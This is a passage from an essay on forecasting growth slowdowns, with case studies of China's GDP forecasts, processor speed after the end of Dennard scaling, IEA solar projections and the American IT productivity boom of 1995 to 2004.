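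Pritchett and Summers also tested their explanation against the middle-income trap, the idea that countries tend to stall at middle incomes, when their wages are too high for simple manufacturing but their firms can't yet compete with those of rich countries. They estimated that a country with average growth and China's 2011 income, about $7,100, had a 4.5% chance of a marked deceleration. With average growth and an income of $20,000, roughly the most dangerous level, the chance was 5.7%. For a country at $7,100 that was growing as fast as China, it was 14.4%. Fast growth therefore added about ten percentage points to the risk, compared with about one for moving through the supposed trap.

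That is good evidence against treating a particular income level as the main danger, but it doesn't fully refute the study by Eichengreen and colleagues. They found that income still mattered after accounting for earlier growth, so the two groups disagree about how much it matters. However, the Eichengreen study's first condition includes only countries that were growing fast, and such countries would tend to slow at any income.

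Pritchett and Summers expected China's slowdown to be abrupt. They looked at 28 spells in which output per person grew more than 6% a year. The median spell lasted nine years, although their method could not detect spells shorter than eight. When a spell ended, growth typically fell by 4.65 percentage points, to 2.1%. China's spell had already lasted from 1977 to 2010, longer than any other in the data. They thought China's politics made a sudden stop even more likely, because investors there relied on arrangements with particular officials, and a shift in power could upset many of these at once. Of 22 countries that moved sharply towards democracy while growing faster than average, 21 slowed afterwards. However, a crash was not their central forecast, and they wrote that nothing in their analysis made a sharp slowdown inevitable.

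### How the forecasts for China turned out

China's official GDP growth was 10.6% in 2010, 7.9% in 2012, 7.0% in 2015 and 6.0% in 2019. The pandemic caused it to swing from 2.3% in 2020 to 8.6% in 2021 and 3.1% in 2022. Since then it has stayed close to 5%, and the figure for 2025, published in January 2026, was 5.0%. Growth in GDP per person was about half a percentage point lower than total growth in the early 2010s and is now slightly higher, because the population has begun to shrink.

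Pritchett and Summers were arguing against several more optimistic forecasts. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected China's output per person to grow 6.6% a year from 2011 to 2030. The World Bank and a Chinese government research centre jointly projected that growth in output per worker would slow from 8.3% a year in 2011–15 to 7.1% in 2016–20 and 6.2% in 2021–25. In October 2013, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that output per person would grow about 6.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. Eichengreen and colleagues list earlier forecasts, including one by the economists Jong-Wha Lee and Kiseok Hong of 6.1 to 7.0% a year for 2011–20. The outcomes below are averages of official growth rates, and the figure for output per worker is approximate.

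| Forecast | Measure and period | Forecast, % a year | Outcome, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2000–10 continues | per person, 2014–23 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Regression on past growth | per person, 2014–23 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Regression on past growth and income | per person, 2014–23 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| IMF | per person, 2014–18 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| OECD | per person, 2011–30 | 6.6 | 5.8 up to 2025 |
| World Bank and Chinese government | per worker, 2011–25 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
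| Lee and Hong | total, 2011–20 | 6.1–7.0 | 6.8 |

Straight extrapolation did worst by a wide margin, so Pritchett and Summers were right on their main point, that past growth is a poor guide to future growth. But they overcorrected. Their simplest equation was 1.5 percentage points too low, a bigger error than that of any of the institutions they thought too optimistic. The version that included income missed by 0.6 points. Their forecast for the full twenty years to 2033 was 3.9% a year, which China would now meet by averaging only about 1.4% per person from 2026 onwards. That forecast had a standard error of 1.6 points, and growth so far is about one standard error above the forecast. The OECD's forecast looks less likely to come true, because China would now need to grow about 9% a year until 2030.

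The IMF's near-perfect score should count for less because the IMF lowered its forecast after the slowdown had shown up in the figures. In January 2013, Eichengreen and colleagues noted that the IMF was still predicting that growth would recover to more than 8.5% and stay there for years.

Lee and Hong projected schooling, capital and productivity separately, combining relationships estimated across countries with facts specific to China. Their range for the 2020s (5.0 to 6.2%) contains the average growth rate so far. This is only weak evidence that mixing the outside and inside views works best, because Lee and Hong were two forecasters among many, and others who relied on facts specific to China did badly. The economic historian Robert Fogel, who was hopeful about the returns to education, predicted growth of 8.4% a year from 2001 to 2040.

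All these scores depend on official statistics, which many economists distrust. Chang-Tai Hsieh and three co-authors estimated in 2019 that China had overstated its growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. If the overstatement has been about 1.5 points throughout, the simplest regression's forecast was exactly right and the IMF's was well off. In *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao prefer the official series because it fits other evidence, such as energy use and construction.

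China's slowdown was gradual on the official figures. The largest one-year fall in growth before the pandemic was 1.7 percentage points, in 2012, and growth fell by less than 2 points over the next seven years. Japan's fall around 1970 had been much steeper. Pritchett and Summers had illustrated a sudden stop with 8% growth in 2014 followed by 2% a year until 2023, and nothing like that happened. But Chinese officials have growth targets to meet, so the published figures may be smoother than actual growth. China also hasn't had the political upheaval that was supposed to cause the stop, so that part of the argument remains untested.

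Eichengreen and colleagues correctly predicted that China would slow, but whether they were right about the income at which it would happen depends on which edition of the data we use. By official growth rates, output per person grew 10.5% a year in the seven years to 2011 and 6.6% a year in the next seven, a drop that easily meets their test for size. On the data they used in 2011, Chinese income was then about $12,000, well short of their $16,740. But the next edition of the same data put Chinese income at only $7,129 in 2010. On that series, 2011 doesn't count because income was below their $10,000 cutoff, and the first year to qualify is 2015, the year they named. Their other threshold, 58% of American income, was wrong on any data, since China slowed long before reaching it. A later version of *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) puts China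 at only 30% of American income in 2023.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

The Chinese government explained the slowdown by pointing to the base effect. In the Government Work Report of March 2016, Premier Li Keqiang said that one percentage point of growth now added as much output as 1.5 points had five years earlier, or 2.5 points ten years earlier. Official growth rates confirm this. If real output in 2005 is 100, they put it at 171 in 2010 and 250 in 2015, so one per cent of output in 2015 was 2.5 times as much as in 2005 and about 1.5 times as much as in 2010.

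The same index gives the amount of output that China added each year:

| Year | Growth, % | Output added (2005 output = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 2010 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| 2015 | 7.0 | 16.4 |
| 2019 | 6.0 | 18.3 |
| 2025 | 5.0 | 20.5 |

China's growth rate fell by a third between 2010 and 2015, but the amount of output it added each year stayed the same. By 2025 the growth rate had fallen to half its 2010 level, but China was adding a quarter more output each year than in 2010.

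But the arithmetic describes the slowdown and doesn't explain it. To keep growing at 10.6%, China would have had to add about 74 units in 2025 instead of 20.5. Li also said that growth gets harder as an economy gets larger, but size alone can't be the reason, because the American economy has grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century as it got larger. Finding out why China's additions didn't keep pace with the total takes evidence about investment, workers and productivity.

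### Matching China to an earlier economy

Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao try to supply that evidence with a model of catch-up. In their model households decide how much to save, savings become capital, and output depends on capital, workers and technology. American technology grows at a constant rate. Chinese technology is a fraction of the American level and rises towards a ceiling, which may lie well below 100%. In the 2023 version the rule was

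Chinese technology = ceiling × *α* × American technology, where ln *α* shrinks by a fixed percentage each year

Here *α* is China's position relative to its own ceiling, and it climbs towards 1. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the ceiling and the speed of the climb that best fitted Chinese productivity from 1995 to 2019. The best fit was a ceiling of 22% of American technology and a speed of 8% a year, which closes half of the remaining gap (measured in logarithms) about every eight years. Capital has a weight of one half in their formula for Chinese output, so total factor productivity is the square root of technology, and the ceiling equals 47% of American productivity.

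In this catch-up model, a country's productivity levels off well below the leader's. The model's long-run predictions depend entirely on that limit, which is as hard to estimate from early data as the ceiling of an S-shaped curve. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues interpret the limit as a measure of how well a country's institutions absorb technology, but they inferred it from the productivity figures and didn't measure institutions directly.

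The two versions of the paper show how much such a forecast can change. The 2023 version projected that American output would be growing faster than Chinese output by 2043, and that Chinese income per person would reach 44% of the American level by 2100. The 2026 version changed those projections to 2034 and 38%. The productivity limit hardly changed, at about 45%. But the United Nations had cut its projection of China's population in 2100 from 767 million to 633 million, and the economists had changed how they projected productivity.

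Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues now use the average path of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan instead of the fitted rule. They align the economies at the year each reached Japan's 1950 income, about $3,100 at 2021 prices. China reached it in 1995, South Korea in 1972 and Taiwan in 1961. In 2023 China was 28 years past that point, as Japan was in 1978, South Korea in 2000 and Taiwan in 1989. Those economies closed little more of their productivity gap with the United States in the years that followed, so the model projects that China will close little more of its own.

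The paper also aligns the economies by their productivity relative to the American level. On this measure, China in 2023 was about where the three other economies had been at the start of the comparison. If China follows their path from that point, it is where Japan was in 1950, with decades of catching up ahead, and its income per person reaches 75% of the American level by 2100, double the forecast from the first alignment. The lower forecast has some support, because China's productivity has been gaining on America's about as slowly as its neighbours' did at the same stage under the first alignment. But China, at 30% of American income, has far more left to copy than Japan had in 1978, which favours the higher forecast.

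The model reproduces China's past growth closely, but this is little evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues calculate that productivity explains 80% of the growth in Chinese income per person since 1978, and the 2026 version of the model takes productivity up to 2023 directly from the data. The fit does test the model's account of saving, which predicts less investment after 2008 than official statistics record. They attribute this gap partly to bad statistics and partly to low-return investment that local governments made for political reasons. The crossover date will be a better test, since it requires Chinese growth to fall from 5.0% to about 1.5% in nine years.

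A computer can also do the matching. Che, Diez and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Medium-Term Growth Prospects for Asia*, an IMF working paper, search the records of many countries for past periods that resemble an Asian country's present situation, and base the forecast on what happened next. They use dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, where a program has to recognise the same word from fast and slow speakers. Suppose one country's growth goes 10, 8, 6 and another's goes 10, 10, 8, 8, 6, 6. Compared year by year, they diverge at once. The technique may pair each year of the first series with two years of the second, and then they match perfectly. To find the best pairing, it fills in a table of running totals:

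total(*i*, *j*) = mismatch between year *i* and year *j* + the smallest of total(*i*−1, *j*), total(*i*, *j*−1) and total(*i*−1, *j*−1)

The last entry in the table measures how different the two histories are after the best possible stretching.

Che and colleagues, who use an algorithm to choose historical comparisons, find that growth is likely to moderate across Asia unless governments undertake ambitious reforms. Conventional growth accounting also predicts slower growth, though its numbers differ. They concede that neither method can foresee a change without precedent in the data, such as a major technological advance. The algorithm removes the temptation to pick a flattering comparison by hand, but researchers still have to decide which features to compare, and a country's income can resemble Japan's in one period while its debts resemble Japan's in another.

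In 2011 Justin Yifu Lin, then the World Bank's chief economist, matched countries by income per person relative to the United States. On his figures, China in 2008 was at 21% of the American level, the same as Japan in 1951, Singapore in 1967, Taiwan in 1975 and South Korea in 1977. Those four grew between 7.6% and 9.2% a year over the next two decades, so Lin thought China could potentially grow 8% a year for another twenty years. Michael Pettis, who teaches finance at Peking University, compared debt and dependence on investment instead, and on those measures China resembled Japan in the late 1980s, just before the crash. He expected China's growth to average 3 to 4% a year over the decade from 2013.

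Official growth over that decade averaged 6.3%, so the forecast from Pettis's comparison was too low, at least on the published figures. He replies that those figures count investments at full cost even when they will never pay for themselves. The forecast from Lin's comparison was too high whichever figures are used, because China would have to grow by about 15% a year until 2028 for his twenty-year period to average 8%.

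## Processor speed and solar power: a trend that broke and a trend that outlasted its forecasts

The causes of a technological slowdown can be easier to establish than those of the Soviet Union's economic slowdown, which economists still debate. Engineers know why processor speeds stopped rising at their old rate around 2004, and some predicted the slowdown. For most of two decades, forecasters expected solar installations to level off, but installations kept rising until 2026.

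### Why processors stopped getting faster

A processor works in time with a clock, and for decades the easiest way to make it faster was to speed up the clock. The first microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors (tiny electronic switches) and a clock that ticked 740,000 times a second, according to González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, breaks down a roughly million-fold gain in processor performance over forty years. Clocks sped up from 3 million to 4 billion ticks a second, a factor of about 1,300. Processors also handled longer numbers (a factor of 4), finished more instructions per tick (a factor of 10 to 20) and had more cores, or separate processing units (a factor of 32). On a logarithmic scale, faster clocks contributed about half of the total gain.

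Clocks could speed up because transistors shrank. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what shrinking does to the power that a switching transistor uses:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its old size. Its capacitance, the charge needed per volt, falls by the same factor. Designers can lower the voltage by that factor too, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half of what it was. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Each generation therefore gave chip makers twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, with no extra heat to remove.

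Lowering the voltage was the step that failed. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Even in an ideal transistor, the leak grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts at room temperature. That figure comes from the heat energy of the electrons, so better manufacturing cannot improve it. By the mid-2000s designers had cut supply voltages from 5 volts to little more than 1, and could not go much further without losing a large share of the chip's power to leakage.

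With the voltage fixed, power per transistor no longer falls, because it changes by a factor of 0.7 (capacitance) × 1 (voltage squared) × 1.4 (clock speed), or about 1. Twice as many transistors therefore produce twice as much heat per square millimetre. Even if clock speed stays the same, heat per square millimetre rises by 40% with each generation.

By the early 2000s, a fast desktop processor drew around 100 watts, close to the most heat that a fan and a block of metal can cheaply remove. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Academies, 2011) shows that chips' power use had grown exponentially for years, partly because designers had raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

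Designers had also gained speed by starting several instructions at once, but this method was reaching its limits too. Hennessy and Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* describes a modern core with up to 60 instructions in progress. About 15 of them are branches, where the program can take either of two paths and the processor has to guess which. To guess all 15 correctly 90% of the time, it must guess each one correctly 99.3% of the time, and few ordinary programs are that predictable. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the work that followed, wasting the energy used to do it.

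Hennessy and Patterson's growth rates for processor performance show the result:

| Period | Growth, % a year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to 1986 | about 25 | 3.1 |
| 1986–2003 | 52 | 1.7 |
| 2003–11 | 23 | 3.3 |
| 2011–15 | 12 | 6.1 |
| 2015–18 | about 3 | 23 |

Seventeen years of growth at 52% made processors about 1,200 times as fast. Seventeen years at 3% would make them 1.7 times as fast.

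A rule of thumb among chip designers roughly accounts for the first drop. Performance rises with the square root of the number of transistors, so doubling the transistors makes a processor about 40% faster. With a clock that was also 40% faster, each generation nearly doubled performance. If a generation takes two years, performance grows about 40% a year with the faster clock and 18% without it.

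After 2004 manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip. Several cores help only with work that can be divided. If a share *s* of a program must run one step after another, then *N* cores speed it up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 1% of a program's work can't be split among cores, 64 cores run the program 39 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can make it more than 100 times as fast. Hennessy and Patterson blame this limit, known as Amdahl's law, and the limit on heat for the slower growth in processor speed in the 2010s.

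### A limit that engineers could calculate

Dennard's 1974 paper already noted that leakage does not shrink along with the transistor. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior executive at Intel, told a conference that if trends continued, chips would give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and as the surface of the Sun by 2015. He used this impossible result to argue that chip designs had to change within a few years, and the dates in his warning were about right.

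But the chip industry's official roadmap for the same year still projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010. Forecasters could know about the limit and still extrapolate past it, presumably hoping that engineers would find a way around it, as they often had before.

This slowdown also differs from Japan's, because the makers of the fastest processors had nobody to catch up with, even before growth fell from 52% to 3%. Phone processors, which started far behind desktop ones, kept improving quickly for another decade, partly by adopting techniques that desktop chips already used. Among the causes of falling growth, the closest match is an input that cannot keep growing. In this case the input was electrical power, which was limited by cooling.

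### Which trend broke?

Whether growth in computing speed slowed depends on the measure. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 1993. According to its published totals, their combined speed grew by about 80% a year from 1993 to 2003 and by about 90% a year from 2003 to 2013. Speed gains in single processors slowed sharply during those two decades, but the totals don't show it because supercomputer builders bought more processors and later added graphics chips. Growth in the combined speed then fell to about 37% a year from 2013 to 2023. By 2013 the largest machine already drew nearly 18 megawatts, and budgets for hardware and electricity could not multiply as they had before.

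Graphics chips carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, each fairly slowly, so they don't need a faster clock. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measure calculations per second per dollar, which have doubled roughly every two years over the long run. They also show that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, equalled 1% of total American investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18% in 2022.

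Suppose someone in 2003 had forecast another twenty years of rapid growth in "computer performance". The forecast would have failed almost at once for programs in which each step needs the result of the one before, but it would have held up well for work that divides easily, such as drawing images or training neural networks. Speed on either kind of work is a legitimate measure of performance, but if a forecaster waits to see which one kept growing before calling it the real trend, no outcome can prove the forecast wrong.

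In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, a forecast that became known as Moore's law. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Over a decade, the first rate gives about 1,000-fold growth and the second 32-fold. According to Hennessy and Patterson, chips began to fall behind the slower rate around 2000, and by 2018 the gap was roughly 15-fold.

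### The solar forecasts

Solar power has an unusually long record of forecasts to check. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its main scenarios for solar, in gigawatts (GW) of capacity, compare with events as follows:

| Edition | Main scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Passed in early 2015 |
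| 2012 | Just over 600 GW in total by 2035 | Passed around the start of 2020 |
| 2015 | Just over 1,000 GW in total by 2040 | Passed in 2022 |
| 2018 | New installations falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | More than 600 GW installed in 2025 |

The 2018 figure comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a well-known chart of these projections, with one line for each edition. Koomey writes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each new edition started from the latest, higher level of yearly installations and then projected that installations would stay roughly constant.

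A simple extrapolation would have done much better. The world installed about 17 GW of solar in 2010 and about 100 GW in 2018, a growth rate of about 25% a year. Seven more years at that rate gives about 475 GW for 2025, which is still too low, but by about a quarter instead of a factor of six.

Like the IEA, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie underestimated solar growth. In 2019 it expected yearly installations to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The actual figure for 2024 was almost 600 GW.

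### Why solar kept growing

What these projections missed was a feedback between price and sales. For many products, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This is an experience curve, also known as Wright's law:

cost = *a* × (total ever produced)^(−*b*)

For solar panels *b* is about 0.32, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Lower prices attract more buyers, and more production lowers the price again. If a 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by *ε*%, then yearly sales are proportional to the total raised to the power *b* × *ε*. Dividing by the total gives its growth rate:

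growth of the total = constant × (total)^(*bε* − 1)

The growth rate stays constant if *bε* equals 1, which for solar requires *ε* to be about 3.1. Additions then keep pace with the total, so there is no base effect. If *ε* is only 2, the growth rate falls by about 22% each time the total doubles, for example from 30% a year to 23%. Buyers responded strongly while solar was becoming cheaper than other sources of electricity in one country after another. To project flat installations, a forecaster had to assume that costs would stop falling, that cheaper panels would attract no new buyers, or that governments would withdraw their support fast enough to cancel the effect of falling costs.

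Solar costs kept falling. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress* that solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 prices. Since 1980 the price had fallen by an average of about 10% a year. The cost of installing a complete solar plant fell 88% between 2010 and 2025, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures cited in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

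It is hard to prove that production caused the fall in cost. Production usually grows exponentially, so a cost that falls with each doubling of production (Wright's law) also falls steadily with time, and either rule fits the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than a steady yearly decline, and that the errors of the two methods were usually in the same direction. Forecasters could therefore have predicted cheaper panels by extending the past decline in cost. The feedback between production and cost matters for forecasting how many panels people will buy.

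The IEA replies to its critics that the *Outlook* presents scenarios, not forecasts. The main scenario assumed the policies that governments had adopted or announced, and in those years solar power still depended on subsidies, many of them due to shrink or expire. This is a fair defense of the early editions, since nobody could be sure that China would support solar on the scale it did. But if governments regularly renew and extend their support, a scenario that assumes otherwise will be too low year after year. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the IEA describing its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function", which sounds a lot like a forecasting tool. Even the IEA's scenarios with stronger climate policy were far too low, according to the review in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook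 systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), so the policy assumption can't fully explain the errors.

The IEA has since changed its outlook considerably. In its 2024 edition, it projects that solar generation will quadruple by 2030 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*).

### How far extrapolated trends usually miss

Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation on a much broader sample than solar panels and processors. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each point in those records, they used the six latest yearly figures up to then to forecast the cost up to twenty years ahead, then compared the forecast with the actual cost. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, for products from transistors to Japanese beer.

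In their model the logarithm of cost falls by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year puts the cost on a higher path for good. The size of the error then depends on how far ahead the forecast looks:

variance of the error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers more years than the data. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for these runs, and the corrected formula matched the historical errors well.

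For solar panels they had 33 yearly changes and a typical shock of about 15%. Their corrected formula gives the following margins, which should contain the outcome about two times in three:

| Years ahead | Cost relative to today, central forecast | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | multiply or divide by 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.37 | multiply or divide by 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.14 | multiply or divide by 3.2 |

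The central forecast, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013, was that solar panels would sell for about $0.27 per watt in 2024. Chinese export panels sold for about $0.10 per watt that year, or $0.07 at 2013 prices. The forecast was nearly four times the inflation-adjusted price, but that price was still within the 95% range, which went down to about $0.06.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The typical yearly shock was about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus 2 percentage points. Extending the 52% trend in processor speed from 2003 to 2013 would have overestimated speed about tenfold. If speed had been as erratic as the cost of other technologies improving at that rate, the standard error after ten years would have been a factor of about six, and the miss would have been about 1.3 standard errors on a log scale. Processor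 speed had been steadier than that before 2003, so this calculation makes the miss look less unusual than it was, but it does show how wide the margins should be for anything that grows by half every year.

*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier test's conclusion that technological progress can be forecast, with errors that grow steadily the further ahead one forecasts. Farmer and Lafond attribute that test to Béla Nagy and colleagues. Neither the test nor Farmer and Lafond's own study found that trends usually bend soon after someone extends them. Farmer and Lafond did find that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast beyond about eleven years, though they had much less data for forecasts that long.

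These results have two limitations. Thirteen technologies without a clear decline in cost, including nuclear power, were left out, and a technology that stalled early is more likely to be in that group. The studies also cover costs, whereas the IEA's worst errors were about quantities, which depend on buyers and governments as well as on engineering.

### The slowdown of 2026

Solar growth has now slowed. According to the trade association SolarPower Europe, yearly installations grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, when they reached 664 GW (RenewEconomy, *The solar age is firmly established*). Other counts for 2025 range from 605 to 655 GW. Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, down 14% from its 2025 figure of 634 GW, and that the research company BloombergNEF expects 556 GW.

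After years of solar forecasts that were too low, some were now too high. In early 2025 BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of installations in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). BloombergNEF cut its forecast to 649 GW in December 2025, to 584 GW the following autumn, and then to 556 GW.

Most of the fall comes from China, which installed more than half of the world's new panels in 2025. China used to guarantee solar producers a fixed price, but in 2025 it made them compete in auctions and sell at market prices. Chinese installations in the first nine months of 2026 were 55% lower than a year earlier, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026).

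A policy change can be temporary, but another cause grows with solar power itself. All panels in a region produce during the same sunny hours, so each new one lowers the price the others earn. Spain had 397 hours of negative electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to pv magazine's *Solar slowing, BNEF asks what's next for the industry* (2026). In the formula above, *ε* is falling, because a price cut attracts fewer buyers when a panel's output is worth little. Panel prices may also fall more slowly. Infobae cites an IEA estimate that more than 90% of Chinese solar component makers are losing money, which suggests that some recent price cuts came from a glut rather than cheaper production.

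Forecasters disagree about how much solar capacity will be added each year. SolarPower Europe says the fall is not a structural slowdown, as pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports, and expects 864 GW a year by 2030. The IEA expects 632 GW and BloombergNEF 658 GW, both about the same as in 2025. If the IEA and BloombergNEF are right, 2025 was close to the inflection point, at least for this decade. Batteries that store solar power for the evening could push additions above those two forecasts. Total capacity is still growing by about 20% a year.

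The IEA is therefore projecting flat installations again, but on better grounds. In 2010 solar power supplied well under 1% of the world's electricity, and there was enough sunlight, land and demand for it to keep growing. Forecasters seem to have predicted a slowdown mainly because they felt that such growth had gone on long enough, which they could have felt in any year. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the solar forecasts for this reason, to argue against people who expect AI to level off soon. Gelsinger based his warning about processors on voltage, heat and the rate of growth, from which he could work out roughly when the trend would become impossible. The best forecast of the solar slowdown was also based on a specific cause. In October 2025 the IEA predicted that installations would slow slightly from 2026 to 2028, citing changes in China and the United States, according to pv magazine's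 *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The forecast was right about the year and the main cause but underestimated the size of the fall.

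## The American productivity boom from computers, 1995 to 2004

In the years when processor speed was growing by about half annually, computers also set off a surge in American labour productivity (output per hour worked). Productivity grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995. It then grew twice as fast, roughly matching its pace before 1973, according to the San Francisco Fed's *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth*. Around 2004 the growth rate fell back to 1.5%, although firms kept buying and using computers. Forecasts of AI's economic effect need to account for how a technology can keep spreading while its contribution to growth shrinks.

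### Where the gains came from and why they ended

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, split productivity growth into its sources. Information technology (IT) here means computer hardware, software and communications equipment, and the figures are percentage points a year:

| Source of growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
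| Total factor productivity in industries that make IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total factor productivity in all other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Everything else, such as buildings and workers' skills | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Making and buying IT accounted for about half of the speed-up in productivity growth after 1995. Nearly all the rest came from higher productivity in industries that don't make IT. The table can't show whether computers also caused that increase.

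Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, argues that computers drove the boom. He finds two waves, the first of which ran from 1995 to 2000 and came mainly from the manufacture of computers and chips. Chip makers had begun releasing a new generation every two years instead of every three. IT producers made up 5% of the economy but supplied over half of the growth in total factor productivity in the late 1990s, according to a passage by Fernald and Bing Wang in Quartz's *Computers aren't making us better workers like they used to*.

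The second wave, from 2000 to 2004, came from industries that used IT heavily. Retailers and wholesalers changed how they tracked sales, managed stock and ordered from suppliers, and the firms that did this well, such as Walmart, took business from those that didn't. Makers of industrial valves used computers to switch from long runs of standard products to customised ones. Finance also computerised early, but Fernald finds that its productivity growth rose after 2004, so finance can't explain the end of the boom.

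Fernald argues that the boom ended because firms had already made the big changes. Once a retailer has rebuilt its supply chain around computers, it can only refine it. The 2008 financial crisis didn't cause the slowdown, which began several years earlier. Housing, finance and natural resources don't explain it either, because the remaining three quarters of the business economy slowed even more than the whole. IT-intensive industries slowed in 50 of the 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.), while other industries slowed in only 35, and by less.

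The economist Robert Gordon concluded more broadly that the IT revolution was mostly over. Byrne and colleagues agreed that the boom had ended in 2004, but they thought a second wave was possible if chips were still improving quickly. They calculated that chip prices, adjusted for quality, had fallen 36% a year from 2006 to 2011, while the official index showed that the decline had almost stopped. But growth in processor speed kept falling after 2011, which weakened their best evidence for a second wave.

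Forecasters were slow to notice that the boom had ended. In 2007 the forecasts of productivity growth that Byrne and colleagues collected still ranged from 2.0% to 2.5% a year, close to the average of 2.25% since 1889. By early 2013 forecasts ranged from 1.55% (Gordon) to 2.1%. Official figures put growth at a little over 1% a year from 2012 to 2019 and closer to 2% since, so Gordon's forecast was the closest for the first period, and the higher forecasts were closer for the second. The 2007 forecasters reasonably expected growth to return to an average, but the 1973–95 average would have been a better guide than the long-run one.

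### Mismeasurement as a rival explanation

Uncounted benefits from free internet services can explain only a small part of the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. People gained search engines, maps and video in those years, but these add little to measured output because they are free. Fernald uses an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee that free internet services were worth about $300 billion a year to American consumers, or 2% of GDP. Even if all of that value appeared within one decade, it would add only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, compared with a slowdown of 1.5 points.

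The statistics were also missing a lot before 2004. The average supermarket stocked two and a half times as many items in 1994 as in 1970, and official figures largely left out the benefit of the wider choice. Measurement errors could explain a slowdown only if they had grown. Fernald finds that productivity growth slowed by similar amounts in industries whose output is easy to measure, such as manufacturing, and in services, whose output is hard to measure.

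Some measurement errors made the boom look bigger than it was. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that mismeasured import and export prices account for about an eighth of the speed-up after 1995. Other errors work in the opposite direction. When an American firm designs a device and has it made abroad, statisticians often classify the firm as a wholesaler and miss its contribution to IT. Nobody has found enough mismeasurement to explain most of the slowdown.

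### Level effects and growth effects

If a technology raises output by 10% over ten years, it adds about one percentage point a year to growth during those years and nothing afterwards, even if nobody stops using it. This is a level effect, because it leaves output permanently higher but growing at its old rate. A growth effect raises the growth rate itself for good. Suppose output starts at 100 and would otherwise grow 2% a year:

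| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 122 | 149 |
| Level effect: 10% gain over the first ten years | 134 | 163 |
| Growth effect: one extra point every year | 134 | 181 |

The two are almost impossible to tell apart for the first decade, and a forecaster who confuses them will be badly wrong about the second.

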